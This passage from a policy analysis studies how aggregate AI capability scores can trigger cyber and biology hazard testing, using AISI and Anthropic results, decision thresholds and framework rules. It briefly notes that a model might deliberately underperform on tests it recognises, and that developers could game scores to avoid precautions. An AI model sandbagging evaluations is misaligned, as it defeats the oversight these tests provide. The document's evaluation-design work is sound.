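| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | about the same as Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 160.4–161.5 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | not estimated separately | not given | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | not given | 8 of 10 |

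Models with higher general scores did better, but the relationship is loose. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 differ by only 3 ECI points, about the margin of error for a single model at this level, yet one never finished and the other finished three times.

When an attack has many steps, a small improvement in a model can greatly increase how often it completes the attack. Suppose a model must pass all 32 steps and has the same chance of passing each one. If that chance is 90 per cent, the model completes the attack 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent it succeeds 19 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent, 52 per cent of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one, but the example shows why completed attacks can increase suddenly while a general score rises steadily. Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, but its best attempt reached step 28.

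Ten runs per model is also a very small sample. If three successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, all three would belong to the same model about a fifth of the time. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, the 95 per cent interval for its true success rate is 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps is better evidence that GPT-5.5 was stronger than Opus 4.6, because every run contributes to it.

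The AISI results and ECI scores may also not be directly comparable. AISI gave each of these models up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per attempt, and their results were still improving at that limit. The ECI uses results from many other tests with other budgets. For GPT-5.5, the two columns may also refer to different versions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls the model GPT-5.5, but the caption to AISI's chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* says GPT-5.5-Cyber. If AISI tested a special cyber version, the ordinary model's ECI is the wrong score to compare with its result.

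Mythos Preview shows the problem more clearly. Its newer version completed the attack in 6 runs, compared with 3 for the earlier version. In 3 of 10 runs, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system. The increase from 3 to 6 could be luck, but no earlier model had completed Cooling Tower. A developer who calculates an aggregate score once and applies it to every later version of a model could miss such a change.

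Over longer periods, cyber skill and broader software skill have grown at similar rates. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. This supports using general progress as a warning that cyber skill is rising, though an individual model can still be stronger at one than the other. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the cyber trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure them properly. Only six tasks in its suite took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

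### A strong model without cyber training

If general ability produces cyber skill, a model should become a better attacker even when its developer doesn't train it to attack. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, comes close to a test of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that the company "did not deliberately train" it on cybersecurity tasks. Leaving out deliberate training is a weaker condition than removing all relevant material, since the model still learned programming and some of its training text came from the public internet.

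Opus 5's general score on the AECI was 162.1, almost the same as the 161.3 scored by Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Both scores have 95 per cent intervals about 8 or 9 points wide. The next table compares both models with Opus 4.8, the previous model in the Opus series. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for these tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
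| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, attempts with any success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without hints and then exploit it. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in the web browser. ExploitBench uses known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and CyScenarioBench simulates operations with several stages.

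Opus 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on every test. It produced working Firefox exploits at six times the rate, although Anthropic had not set out to teach it this skill. A developer who skipped the cyber tests because the model had received no cyber training would have missed a large increase in a hazardous capability. This is good evidence for treating general improvement as a reason to test further.

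Opus 5 and Mythos 5 found flaws about equally often, but Mythos 5 was much better at turning them into working attacks. The AECI did not reflect this difference. A cut-off based on it would have treated the two models alike, or the score would have ranked Opus 5 slightly higher.

In AISI's tests of an early version of Opus 5, which Anthropic also published, the gap nearly closed. The model completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI judged comparable to both Mythos models. On "Doing Life", a similar range with basic defences such as anti-virus software, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any other model, but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. These networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so breaking into them may depend more on planning and persistence, which general training improves, than on writing difficult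 new exploits.

The separation between general ability and cyber skill was partial, and its cause is uncertain. Opus 5's lag in exploit development might be due to its lack of cyber training, some other difference between the models, or a difference in general ability too small for the AECI to detect. The best way to find out would be to train two copies of the same model, one with cyber tasks and one without, and compare them.

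### Where specific tests fall short in biology

Relying on specific tests instead of a general score is a reasonable response to the case of Opus 5. In biology, however, the automatically graded ones have been misleading in much the same way.

On VCT, a set of virology questions that include images, experts answered 22 per cent correctly on average. Opus 5 scored 59 per cent, Mythos 5 scored 56 and Opus 4.8 scored 47. Opus 5 also matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most of the other automated biology tests. In one, a model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others and designs new sequences that should score well. The company behind that task gave it to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and Opus 5's average beat three-quarters of them on both parts.

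Anthropic then gave the models a more open-ended task. Each had 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to plan and carry out the design of 30 proteins that attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts and got stuck checking its own work in both. In one, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours.

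Anthropic cited this result when it concluded that Opus 5 was less capable than Mythos 5 of helping a well-resourced team develop a new biological weapon. Three runs are weak evidence for a ranking, and a user who knew about the habit might be able to prompt the model to avoid it. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experts. But the project revealed a weakness that the shorter tests had missed. Those tests, like most of the benchmarks behind an aggregate score, give the model a clear task with a checkable answer, so when a biology test and a general score agree, a developer can't assume that one independently confirms the other.

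Anthropic found a similar contrast in Mythos Preview. The model was the first to come close to leading experts on both parts of the RNA task, and it helped people write a better laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus. In another trial, biologists with doctorates used it to plan catastrophic scenarios, and specialists judged whether the plans would work. Every plan had critical shortcomings, including those the model produced on its own. The specialists who examined the model said it was good at bringing together published work, but made plans too complicated and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

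Mythos Preview is also an exception to the rule that more capable models do better on hazard tests. Anthropic considered it much more capable than Opus 4.6, but it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 at designing DNA fragments that could get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The exception may not mean much, because Anthropic doubts that differences on this test would carry over to real attempts.

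These trials all measured plans, designs or answers, but Hong and colleagues (2026) measured laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that imitate steps in producing a virus. About four people completed the whole set of tasks with the models (5.2 per cent), compared with about five without them (6.6 per cent).

In this trial, help from models that scored highly on biology questions did not make most novices competent laboratory workers, but the models may still have had an effect. So few participants succeeded that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 9 percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of about 6, which would nearly double it. The models also dated from mid-2025 and were considerably weaker than Mythos 5 or Opus 5. Nobody has published a comparable trial with models of that strength.

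### From ability to harm

In cyber, too, success on a test overstates how easily a model could attack a real organisation. AISI gives the model a foothold inside the network and tells it what to achieve. No defenders respond, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The later break-in at Hugging Face, during an evaluation of OpenAI's models, showed that models can break into real companies. But a single incident doesn't give a success rate, and nobody can yet convert the number of steps a model completes on a cyber range into a probability of breaching a given company.

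Even a model that could breach the company might not increase the number of attacks, because developers restrict what users can do with it. Anthropic hired three outside firms to try to get past the cyber safeguards on Opus 5. One spent about 100 hours and completed a single example task, using a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. The other two completed none. An aggregate score measured with the safeguards off doesn't depend on how strong they are. Such a score is appropriate for measuring capability and for judging what a thief with a stolen copy could do, but not for predicting how much harm the released product will cause.

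The same skill also helps defenders. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations, many of which were using Mythos Preview to check their own code. The number was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. The rise seems to be a direct effect of a more capable model, though Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl tried Mythos Preview too, and it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's code was already heavily checked, including by other AI tools.

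If defenders find and fix a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it. The harm from a given level of cyber skill therefore depends partly on who gets access to the model first and how quickly organisations install fixes. Two models with identical scores on every cyber test could have opposite effects if one went to software maintainers months before its public release and the other went to everyone on the same day.

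## Setting the cut-off and combining the score with specific tests

An aggregate score can't establish that a model is dangerous, so a developer has to decide how likely the danger must be before taking precautions. That threshold depends on how much worse it would be to miss a dangerous model than to take precautions with a harmless one.

### The cost-based cut-off

Let p be the probability that a model has a hazardous capability, given its aggregate score. A false alarm means taking a precaution with a harmless model, and a miss means failing to take it with a dangerous one. The developer has two options:

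- If it acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm.
- If it does not act, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss.

Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher than that of doing nothing. Rearranging gives the rule:

act when p ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) derives the same rule for programs that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. If both errors are equally harmful, the developer should act when the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 50 per cent. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act at 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. It can therefore be right to take precautions over a model that is probably harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan,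 2001) gives the similar example of a bank refusing a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Elkan warns that people often measure the two costs from different starting points. For example, one loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although either refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of money. For a safety trigger, the cost of a miss is the harm the precaution would have prevented, minus the cost of taking it. If a filter would stop only half of the attacks, the cost of a miss includes only half of the harm.

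The rule also gives a different cut-off for each precaution. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy. Similarly, a developer can start further tests at a much lower probability than it would need for a halt.

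### A worked example

Suppose that on a scale like the public ECI, a model with a score of 160 has an even chance of being able to carry out a serious cyberattack. The score at which models acquire this ability varies around 160 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, which is the prediction error. All of these figures are invented. The probability for a given score is then:

p = Φ((score − 160) ÷ 4)

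Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. It equals 4.8 per cent at 1.67 standard deviations below the mean. So if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 160 − 1.67 × 4, or 153.3.

If the best models improve by 15 points a year, they will take about five months to get from 153.3 to 160, the score at which a model is as likely as not to have the capability. The developer can use this time to prepare. But about one model in 21 with a score of 153.3 already has the capability, and in those cases the developer gets no warning.

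The next table shows how the cut-off and the warning time depend on the prediction error and on the cost of a miss.

| Prediction error | Miss costs 5 false alarms | Miss costs 20 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 158.1 (1.5 months) | 156.7 (2.7 months) | 155.3 (3.7 months) |
| 4 points | 156.1 (3.1 months) | 153.3 (5.3 months) | 150.7 (7.5 months) |
| 8 points | 152.3 (6.2 months) | 146.7 (10.7 months) | 141.4 (14.9 months) |

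A larger error lowers the cut-off and lengthens the warning, but this doesn't help the developer, which has to start earlier because it knows less and will spend more time and money on harmless models. With an error of 8 points and a cost ratio of 20, even GPT-5 (ECI 150) would have set off the trigger.

The prediction error has to include the uncertainty in the score itself. Epoch's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies a standard error of about 2 points. If the 4 points in the example covered only the differences between models, the total error would be √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points, and the cut-off would fall to 152.5.

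In practice, the hardest part is finding the figures of 160 and 4. A developer could run cyber tests on many models and see how the pass rate changes with the aggregate score. But until a model passes, the developer has to estimate the even-odds point by extrapolating or asking experts. Ling and Sheng point out that the rule depends on accurate probabilities. They also describe a method that needs an accurate ranking instead. The analyst tries many cut-offs on past cases and keeps the one whose errors add up to the smallest loss. This requires past examples of both dangerous and harmless models. The first cut-off for a new hazard will therefore be largely a judgement, and the developer should revise it as test results come in.

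### Sudden jumps

The five-month warning depends on scores rising smoothly, but developers finish models one at a time. Suppose a company's current model scores 153, just below the cut-off, and its next one scores 158. The company gets no warning, and the new model has a 31 per cent chance of being dangerous. Jumps of this size are realistic, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are about 5 points apart on the public ECI. A larger jump, from 152 to 162, would raise the probability from 2 to 69 per cent.

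One remedy is to score each model several times during training, as some developers do, though a benchmark may reveal little about a model that hasn't been through the later stages of training. The Frontier Model Forum says companies also face fewer surprises if they increase capabilities in small, planned steps.

Another remedy is to start preparing at a lower score. If safeguards take three months to build, a developer that expects smooth progress should begin 3.75 points before the cut-off of 153.3, at 149.6. If its next model could be 10 points better than the current one, it should begin at 143.3 to be sure of starting before any model passes the cut-off. This would be expensive, so more frequent scoring could save more than it costs by reducing the largest jump the developer has to plan for.

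### From tolerable risk to a cut-off

A company that uses this rule has to estimate the harm from a miss, most of which would fall on other people. If it counted only a quarter of that harm, the cost ratio in the example would drop from 20 to 5. The cut-off would rise to 156.1, and the trigger would fire about two months later.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose starting from an explicit limit on risk, for example that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a certain number of percentage points. The developer would then work out how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without safeguards, and make that level its capability threshold.

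The method can also set a cut-off on an aggregate score. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would raise the annual probability of a major attack by 1 percentage point, and that society will tolerate an increase of 0.05 points. The developer can then release a model without safeguards only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 5 per cent. In the worked example, this limit gives a cut-off of 153.4.

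Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle such decisions. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers. They therefore recommend that risk limits inform capability thresholds but not determine them, and that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

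They also argue that regulators are better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives. Regulators could use other industries as models, such as the Dutch nuclear industry, where the limit for an accident that kills ten times as many people is a hundred times stricter. A regulator that took the same view of AI would give very large disasters extra weight, which would lower the cut-off.

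### Level, gap and rise

The cut-off in the example is a fixed score, so anyone who knows a model's score can easily check whether it has reached the cut-off. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) cites UK government guidance that thresholds should be specific enough for different observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met them. A fixed score meets this standard much more easily than a phrase such as "meaningfully improved assistance". But once the best models have passed the cut-off, every new leading model sets off the trigger, and it no longer helps the developer decide which to examine first.

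A gap trigger depends on how far a model is from the frontier. Suppose a developer tests only models within 10 points of the best one. When the best model scores 155, the rule exempts models below 145. If the best score rises 15 points a year, the exemption limit rises with it, reaching 153.3 in less than seven months and 160 in a year, so the developer will exempt models that are as likely as not to be dangerous.

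A weaker model adds little danger when people can already use a stronger one, as supporters of a gap rule could reply, but only if the stronger one is equally easy to misuse. A weaker model that anyone can download may add more risk than a stronger one behind good safeguards. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if each company counts the models it expects from its competitors as part of the existing risk, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still left the choice of baseline open.

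A safer version compares the new model with one that the developer has tested and found safe without safeguards. The developer replaces this reference model only when a stronger model passes the tests. A developer can also compare a new model with one that is safe only because of its safeguards, but then the new model needs the same safeguards.

A rise trigger fires when a score has increased by a certain amount. The Frontier Model Forum says many developers may set this amount in advance, however far they think the model is from danger, because benchmarks can miss unexpected abilities. Developers should measure the increase from the last fully tested model. If they measure it from the previous release, a rule that fires at 5 points will never fire for a series of 4-point improvements.

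Rise triggers are also sensitive to noise. If each of two scores has an independent standard error of 2 points, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.8. A 5-point trigger will fire about 4 per cent of the time when the model has not improved, and it will miss a true improvement of 7 points about 24 per cent of the time.

A fixed level is the best basis for the main obligation, because the danger depends on what a model can do, not how it compares with others. A trigger based on a rise in score is a useful backstop in case the developer has set the level too high. Some models need testing whatever their scores, such as those trained mainly on biological sequences or those with a new ability that could help with laboratory work. The Forum adds that an unexpectedly low score may also be worth investigating, since the test set-up may be faulty or the model may be underperforming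 on purpose.

### Margins, retests and revised scales

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. The cut-off of 153.3 already includes a margin of 6.7 points for prediction error and the serious harm a miss could cause, so lowering it again for the same reasons would count them twice. A further margin makes sense for changes that the 4-point error doesn't cover. For example, users often find better prompts and tools after a model's release. If these typically add 2 points, the developer should lower the cut-off to 151.3.

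The same reasoning gives the time until the next test. A company whose best model scores 148 and whose models improve by 1.25 points a month will reach 153.3 in a little over four months. If safeguards take three months to build, the company has about one month before it must either test again or start building. A sudden jump in scores could shorten this time, so the company should also test after any large training run or update. For a model already on the market, the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid for a limited period, because an ability that nobody could draw out at release may be accessible a few months later.

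Scores can also change when the scale is revised, even if the models have not changed, as when Claude Opus 5 went from 63 to 51 on the Intelligence Index. The developer should score the same set of models on both versions, including several near the cut-off, and choose a new cut-off that flags the same ones. It should then re-estimate the prediction error, because the new set of tests may predict the hazard better or worse than the old one. Until both steps are finished, the developer should keep using the old version, but also run the specific tests on any model that only the new version flags.

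### Testing first or acting at once

So far, the developer has had to choose between acting and doing nothing. If a specific test is available, the developer can also test the model and act only if the result is positive. Doctors face the same three options. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer replaced a single threshold with two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and starts treatment without a test above the upper one.

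Suppose that a cyber test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models and clears 90 per cent of harmless ones, and that running it costs a twentieth as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 20, the expected costs are:

- do nothing: 20 × p
- test, and act on a positive result: 0.05 + 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × 20 × p
- act without testing: 1 − p

Testing is the cheapest option when p is between 0.8 and 29 per cent, which corresponds to scores between 150.4 and 157.8 in the worked example. Because a test costs less than a false alarm, the developer should start testing about 3 points below the single cut-off of 153.3.

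If a model scores above 157.8, the developer should introduce safeguards whatever the specific test finds. A model with a score of 160, for example, has an even chance of being dangerous, and after a negative result the probability is still 10 per cent, twice the level that justifies action. If the test detected 99 per cent of dangerous models, a negative result would reduce the probability to 1.1 per cent, and the developer could reasonably rely on it. The weight a high aggregate score deserves therefore depends on how good the specific test is.

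### Requiring both results or accepting either

A developer that has both an aggregate score and a specific test result needs a rule for combining them. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* describes two simple rules from medicine. Under the AND rule, a doctor diagnoses the disease only if both tests are positive. Under the OR rule, one positive test is enough.

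Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. The aggregate score, used as a broad screen, flags 95 per cent of the dangerous models (a sensitivity of 0.95) and clears 60 per cent of the harmless ones (a specificity of 0.60). The specific test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90. If the two make errors independently, the AND rule catches 0.95 × 0.90 × 10, or 8.55, of the dangerous models. It also flags 0.40 × 0.10 × 90, or 3.6, of the harmless ones. The last two columns of the table give the total loss from misses and false alarms, expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms and excluding the cost of testing.

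| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 20 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 9.5 | 36 | 46 | 86 |
| Specific test only | 9 | 9 | 29 | 109 |
| Both positive (AND) | 8.55 | 3.6 | 32.6 | 148.6 |
| Either positive (OR) | 9.95 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 46.4 |

If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the best rule is to run the specific test on every model and ignore the screen. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, taking precautions when either the screen or the specific test is positive is much better than any other rule, even though it leads to precautions for nearly half of the harmless models. This rule becomes better than using the specific test alone when a miss is worse than about 34 false alarms.

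The main advantage of the AND rule is that the developer can run the screen first and give the specific test only to the models it flags, which here means 45.5 tests instead of 100. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that health programmes use this sequence to diagnose HIV. The second test can be slower and more expensive because fewer people need it.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

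The figures in the table assume that a model that fools one test is no more likely than others to fool the second. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that analysts often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics, although real test results may be correlated. Two AI tests could share errors because they use the same faulty harness or because both consist of short tasks with checkable answers. A model might also deliberately underperform on any test it recognises.

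*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives formulas that allow for shared errors by adding a covariance to the independent result. For the AND rule, they are:

- sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance among dangerous models
- false alarm rate = (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + covariance among harmless models

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. If both covariances are 0.03, the AND rule produces 6.3 false alarms instead of the 3.6 it would produce if the errors were independent. The OR rule catches 9.65 dangerous models instead of 9.95, so its misses rise from 0.05 to 0.35. Each rule loses part of the benefit a developer would choose it for, because the second test repeats more of the first one's mistakes. For example, the specific test repeats 17.5 per cent of the screen's false alarms instead of 10 per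 cent. However, the AND rule catches slightly more dangerous models (8.85), and the OR rule produces slightly fewer false alarms (38.7).

The specific test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models that the screen misses when the two tests' errors are independent, but only 30 per cent when the errors have a covariance of 0.03. A specific test is therefore most useful when it differs from the battery, for example by giving the model a long, open-ended project instead of more short questions.

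The effect of the correlation is limited. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the sensitivity of the AND rule can't fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus 1. In the example, that is 0.85, so the rule catches at least 8.5 of the 10 dangerous models. The false alarm rate of the OR rule can't exceed the sum of the two tests' rates, so it raises at most 45 false alarms.

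### Starting tests without excusing models

If a developer gives the specific test only to models with a high aggregate score, it is also using low scores to exempt the others. Koessler and colleagues argue against a similar use of training compute. They would use compute to identify models for further scrutiny, but consider it too imperfect an indicator of risk to set the conditions for going ahead with a risky activity. The same argument applies to aggregate scores, which tracked knowledge of hazardous subjects about as well as compute did in the study by Ren and colleagues.

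The two uses also differ in how the developer discovers a mistake. If a high score leads to unnecessary tests, the results will reveal the error, but if a low score leads the developer to skip necessary tests, it may learn of the error only after someone has misused the model. Without those tests, the developer also can't find out how often its screen fails. Testing a random sample of the excused models would help little, because in the example only 0.5 of the 54.5 excused models is dangerous, so a sample of 11 would contain a dangerous one only about a tenth of the time.

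The most obvious objection is the burden of extra testing. Testing the 54.5 excused models would catch another 0.45 dangerous ones on average and add 5.4 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the net benefit, measured in false alarms, is 20 × 0.45 − 5.4, or 3.6. That justifies the extra tests only if the burden of each is less than about 7 per cent of that of a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the limit rises to 73 per cent. The benefit almost disappears if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and the errors are correlated as described above.

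The objection is strong against running a full attack simulation on every small model, but weak against a cheap automated test of the particular hazard. A developer could use the aggregate score to decide how thoroughly to test. Every model would take the automated cyber and biology tests, and a high aggregate score or a worrying result would lead to expert testing. This would be stricter than the screening the Frontier Model Forum describes, which usually exempts models well below the frontier. It would also catch specialised models more often, since the screen's sensitivity of 0.95 comes from past models and may be much lower for a model trained mainly on one dangerous skill.

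A second objection is delay, since tests of particular skills can take a couple of weeks, but a developer can allow some uses of the model before the tests finish. The Forum mentions limited releases to trusted partners while testing continues, and temporary safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result. These options work better against misuse by the public than against dangers that arise inside the company.

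The hardest objection to answer is that a good specific test may not exist. The developer would then have almost nothing to rely on except the aggregate score. In that case, it makes sense to apply the cost-based cut-off to the score alone and introduce safeguards when a model reaches it. A low score would still be weak evidence of safety, but the developer could look for early signs of the hazard in other ways.

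Pistillo proposes testing for "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability. He wants standards bodies to agree on a list so that every company tests for the same ones. Tests of components should be easier to build than a test of the whole ability, and they would measure the hazard more directly than a general score. But the list could be wrong. The Forum points out that a model may fail a test of one supposedly essential step and still help an attacker in another way. An attacker could also combine two models that each have a component the other lacks.

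### Incentives to keep a score low

Once a score can lead to expensive precautions, a developer has a reason to keep it low. Koessler and colleagues raise this concern about risk estimates. Setting a limit in advance prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable, but the developer can still exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that developers bring in outside assessors and ask each to judge only one step of an attack.

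A company could similarly lower a model's benchmark score by leaving out the benchmarks on which the model does best, using a weak harness, limiting the computing power for each question, or submitting an early version. It could also stop training just below the cut-off.

A broad battery protects against some of these tactics. If a score is the plain average of 40 benchmarks on a common scale, lowering one result by 20 points lowers the average by only 0.5. To lower the average by 5 points, the company would have to do the same on ten benchmarks, which outsiders would be more likely to notice. But a broad battery would not protect against a weak harness or a tight computing budget, which could lower all 40 results at once.

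Using many benchmarks even makes the score easier to manipulate if the company can choose which results to submit. Suppose a model's results on the 40 benchmarks vary around its average with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average of ten randomly selected results would usually be within about 2 points of the true average. The average of the ten lowest would be about 7.5 points too low, which is enough to move a model from 160 to below 153.3. A regulator should therefore specify the benchmarks, the harness and the computing budget, and treat a missing result as a reason for further testing.

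Companies also want high scores because they use them to attract customers. This partly offsets the incentive to score low, provided that the same score is used for both marketing and the safety decision. A rule could use the highest score a company has published or achieved internally. Otherwise, the company could advertise a result from its most powerful setting and submit a lower one for the safety decision.

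Separating the staff who assess models from those who build them can also help, and most frontier developers do this, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some also write down their test methods and scoring rules in advance, which makes it harder to adjust them after seeing the results. The Forum cautions that this isn't always desirable, because testers often discover the flaws in a method only when they use it.

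If a company keeps a model just below the cut-off by really limiting what it can do, the rule has reduced the danger. But the company could limit only the aggregate score, by cutting back on mathematics and office tasks while continuing to train the model for cyber. The score would then stay the same as the model became a better attacker. This is easier with a broader battery of tests, because cyber makes up a smaller share of the score. A low aggregate score therefore shouldn't override a worrying result on a specific test.

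## How safety frameworks and laws use general measures

Laws and company frameworks measure general capability mainly by results on a few well-known benchmarks and the amount of computation used in training. They rarely use more complex aggregate scores such as the ECI. A developer whose model exceeds a limit on one of these simpler measures usually has to test the model more thoroughly or report it to a regulator. Most rules require evidence about a particular hazard before the developer has to add safeguards against it.

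### Benchmarks that start fuller testing

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for companies whose models are well behind the best ones. It is an undated draft, with reference scores from models released in 2024. A company that adopts it can put off intensive hazard tests as long as three conditions hold:

- Its models score below a "General Capability Threshold" on every benchmark in a list. METR's examples include MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
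- Its models score below "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" on cheap tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- It has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data.

If any condition fails, the company must run full evaluations of hazardous capabilities. If it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting them that its security is good enough for the model, it must also halt frontier development.

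METR left the cut-offs blank for each company to fill in, but wants those for general measures set conservatively below the best results of early 2024. For comparison, it lists GPT-4o's scores of 85.7 per cent on MMLU and 76.6 per cent on MATH.

Under the template, a high enough score on any one benchmark is enough to start the hazard tests. Suppose a company chooses cut-offs of 80 for MMLU, 70 for MATH and 85 for HumanEval. A model that scores 75, 60 and 90 would be tested because of its HumanEval score, even though its average of 75 is below the average cut-off of 78. The rule therefore catches some specialised models that an average would miss, but it also raises more false alarms.

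The exemption uses a fixed date as its reference point, so its limit doesn't rise with the frontier the way it would under a gap trigger. Fewer companies will qualify for it each year.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, uses a single benchmark as its trigger. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the company's AGI Readiness Policy, which sets a threshold of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. If a model exceeds this threshold at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests aren't ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are.

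A score of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench was once close to the best available. METR's template lists 48.8 per cent for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on problems from April and May 2024. The benchmark adds new problems over time, so a cut-off is clear only if it specifies which period the problems come from.

Magic's policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and biological weapons. Coding skill is closely related to the first two but only loosely to biology, so a model that was good at biology and mediocre at programming would not set off the trigger. This weakness is tolerable for a company that trains only coding models. METR's template lists the same benchmark under AI research, as a low-effort test of that one hazard, so Magic and METR infer different things from the same result.

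Microsoft's framework has a similar first stage but no published numerical threshold. The company checks each model for "frontier capabilities" during training, after training and before release, and at least every six months. Only models that show these capabilities get a deeper assessment of particular hazards.

### Why laws count training compute

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text of 27 July 2026), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate the model, test it against adversarial use, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack, according to Uuk (2026) in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act.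 It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

A provider or the Commission can also use benchmarks and other indicators to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities, which places it in the class. The Commission can designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria in an annex to the Act that include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. *Article 52* of the Act also lets a provider argue that a model above the compute limit exceptionally presents no systemic risk.

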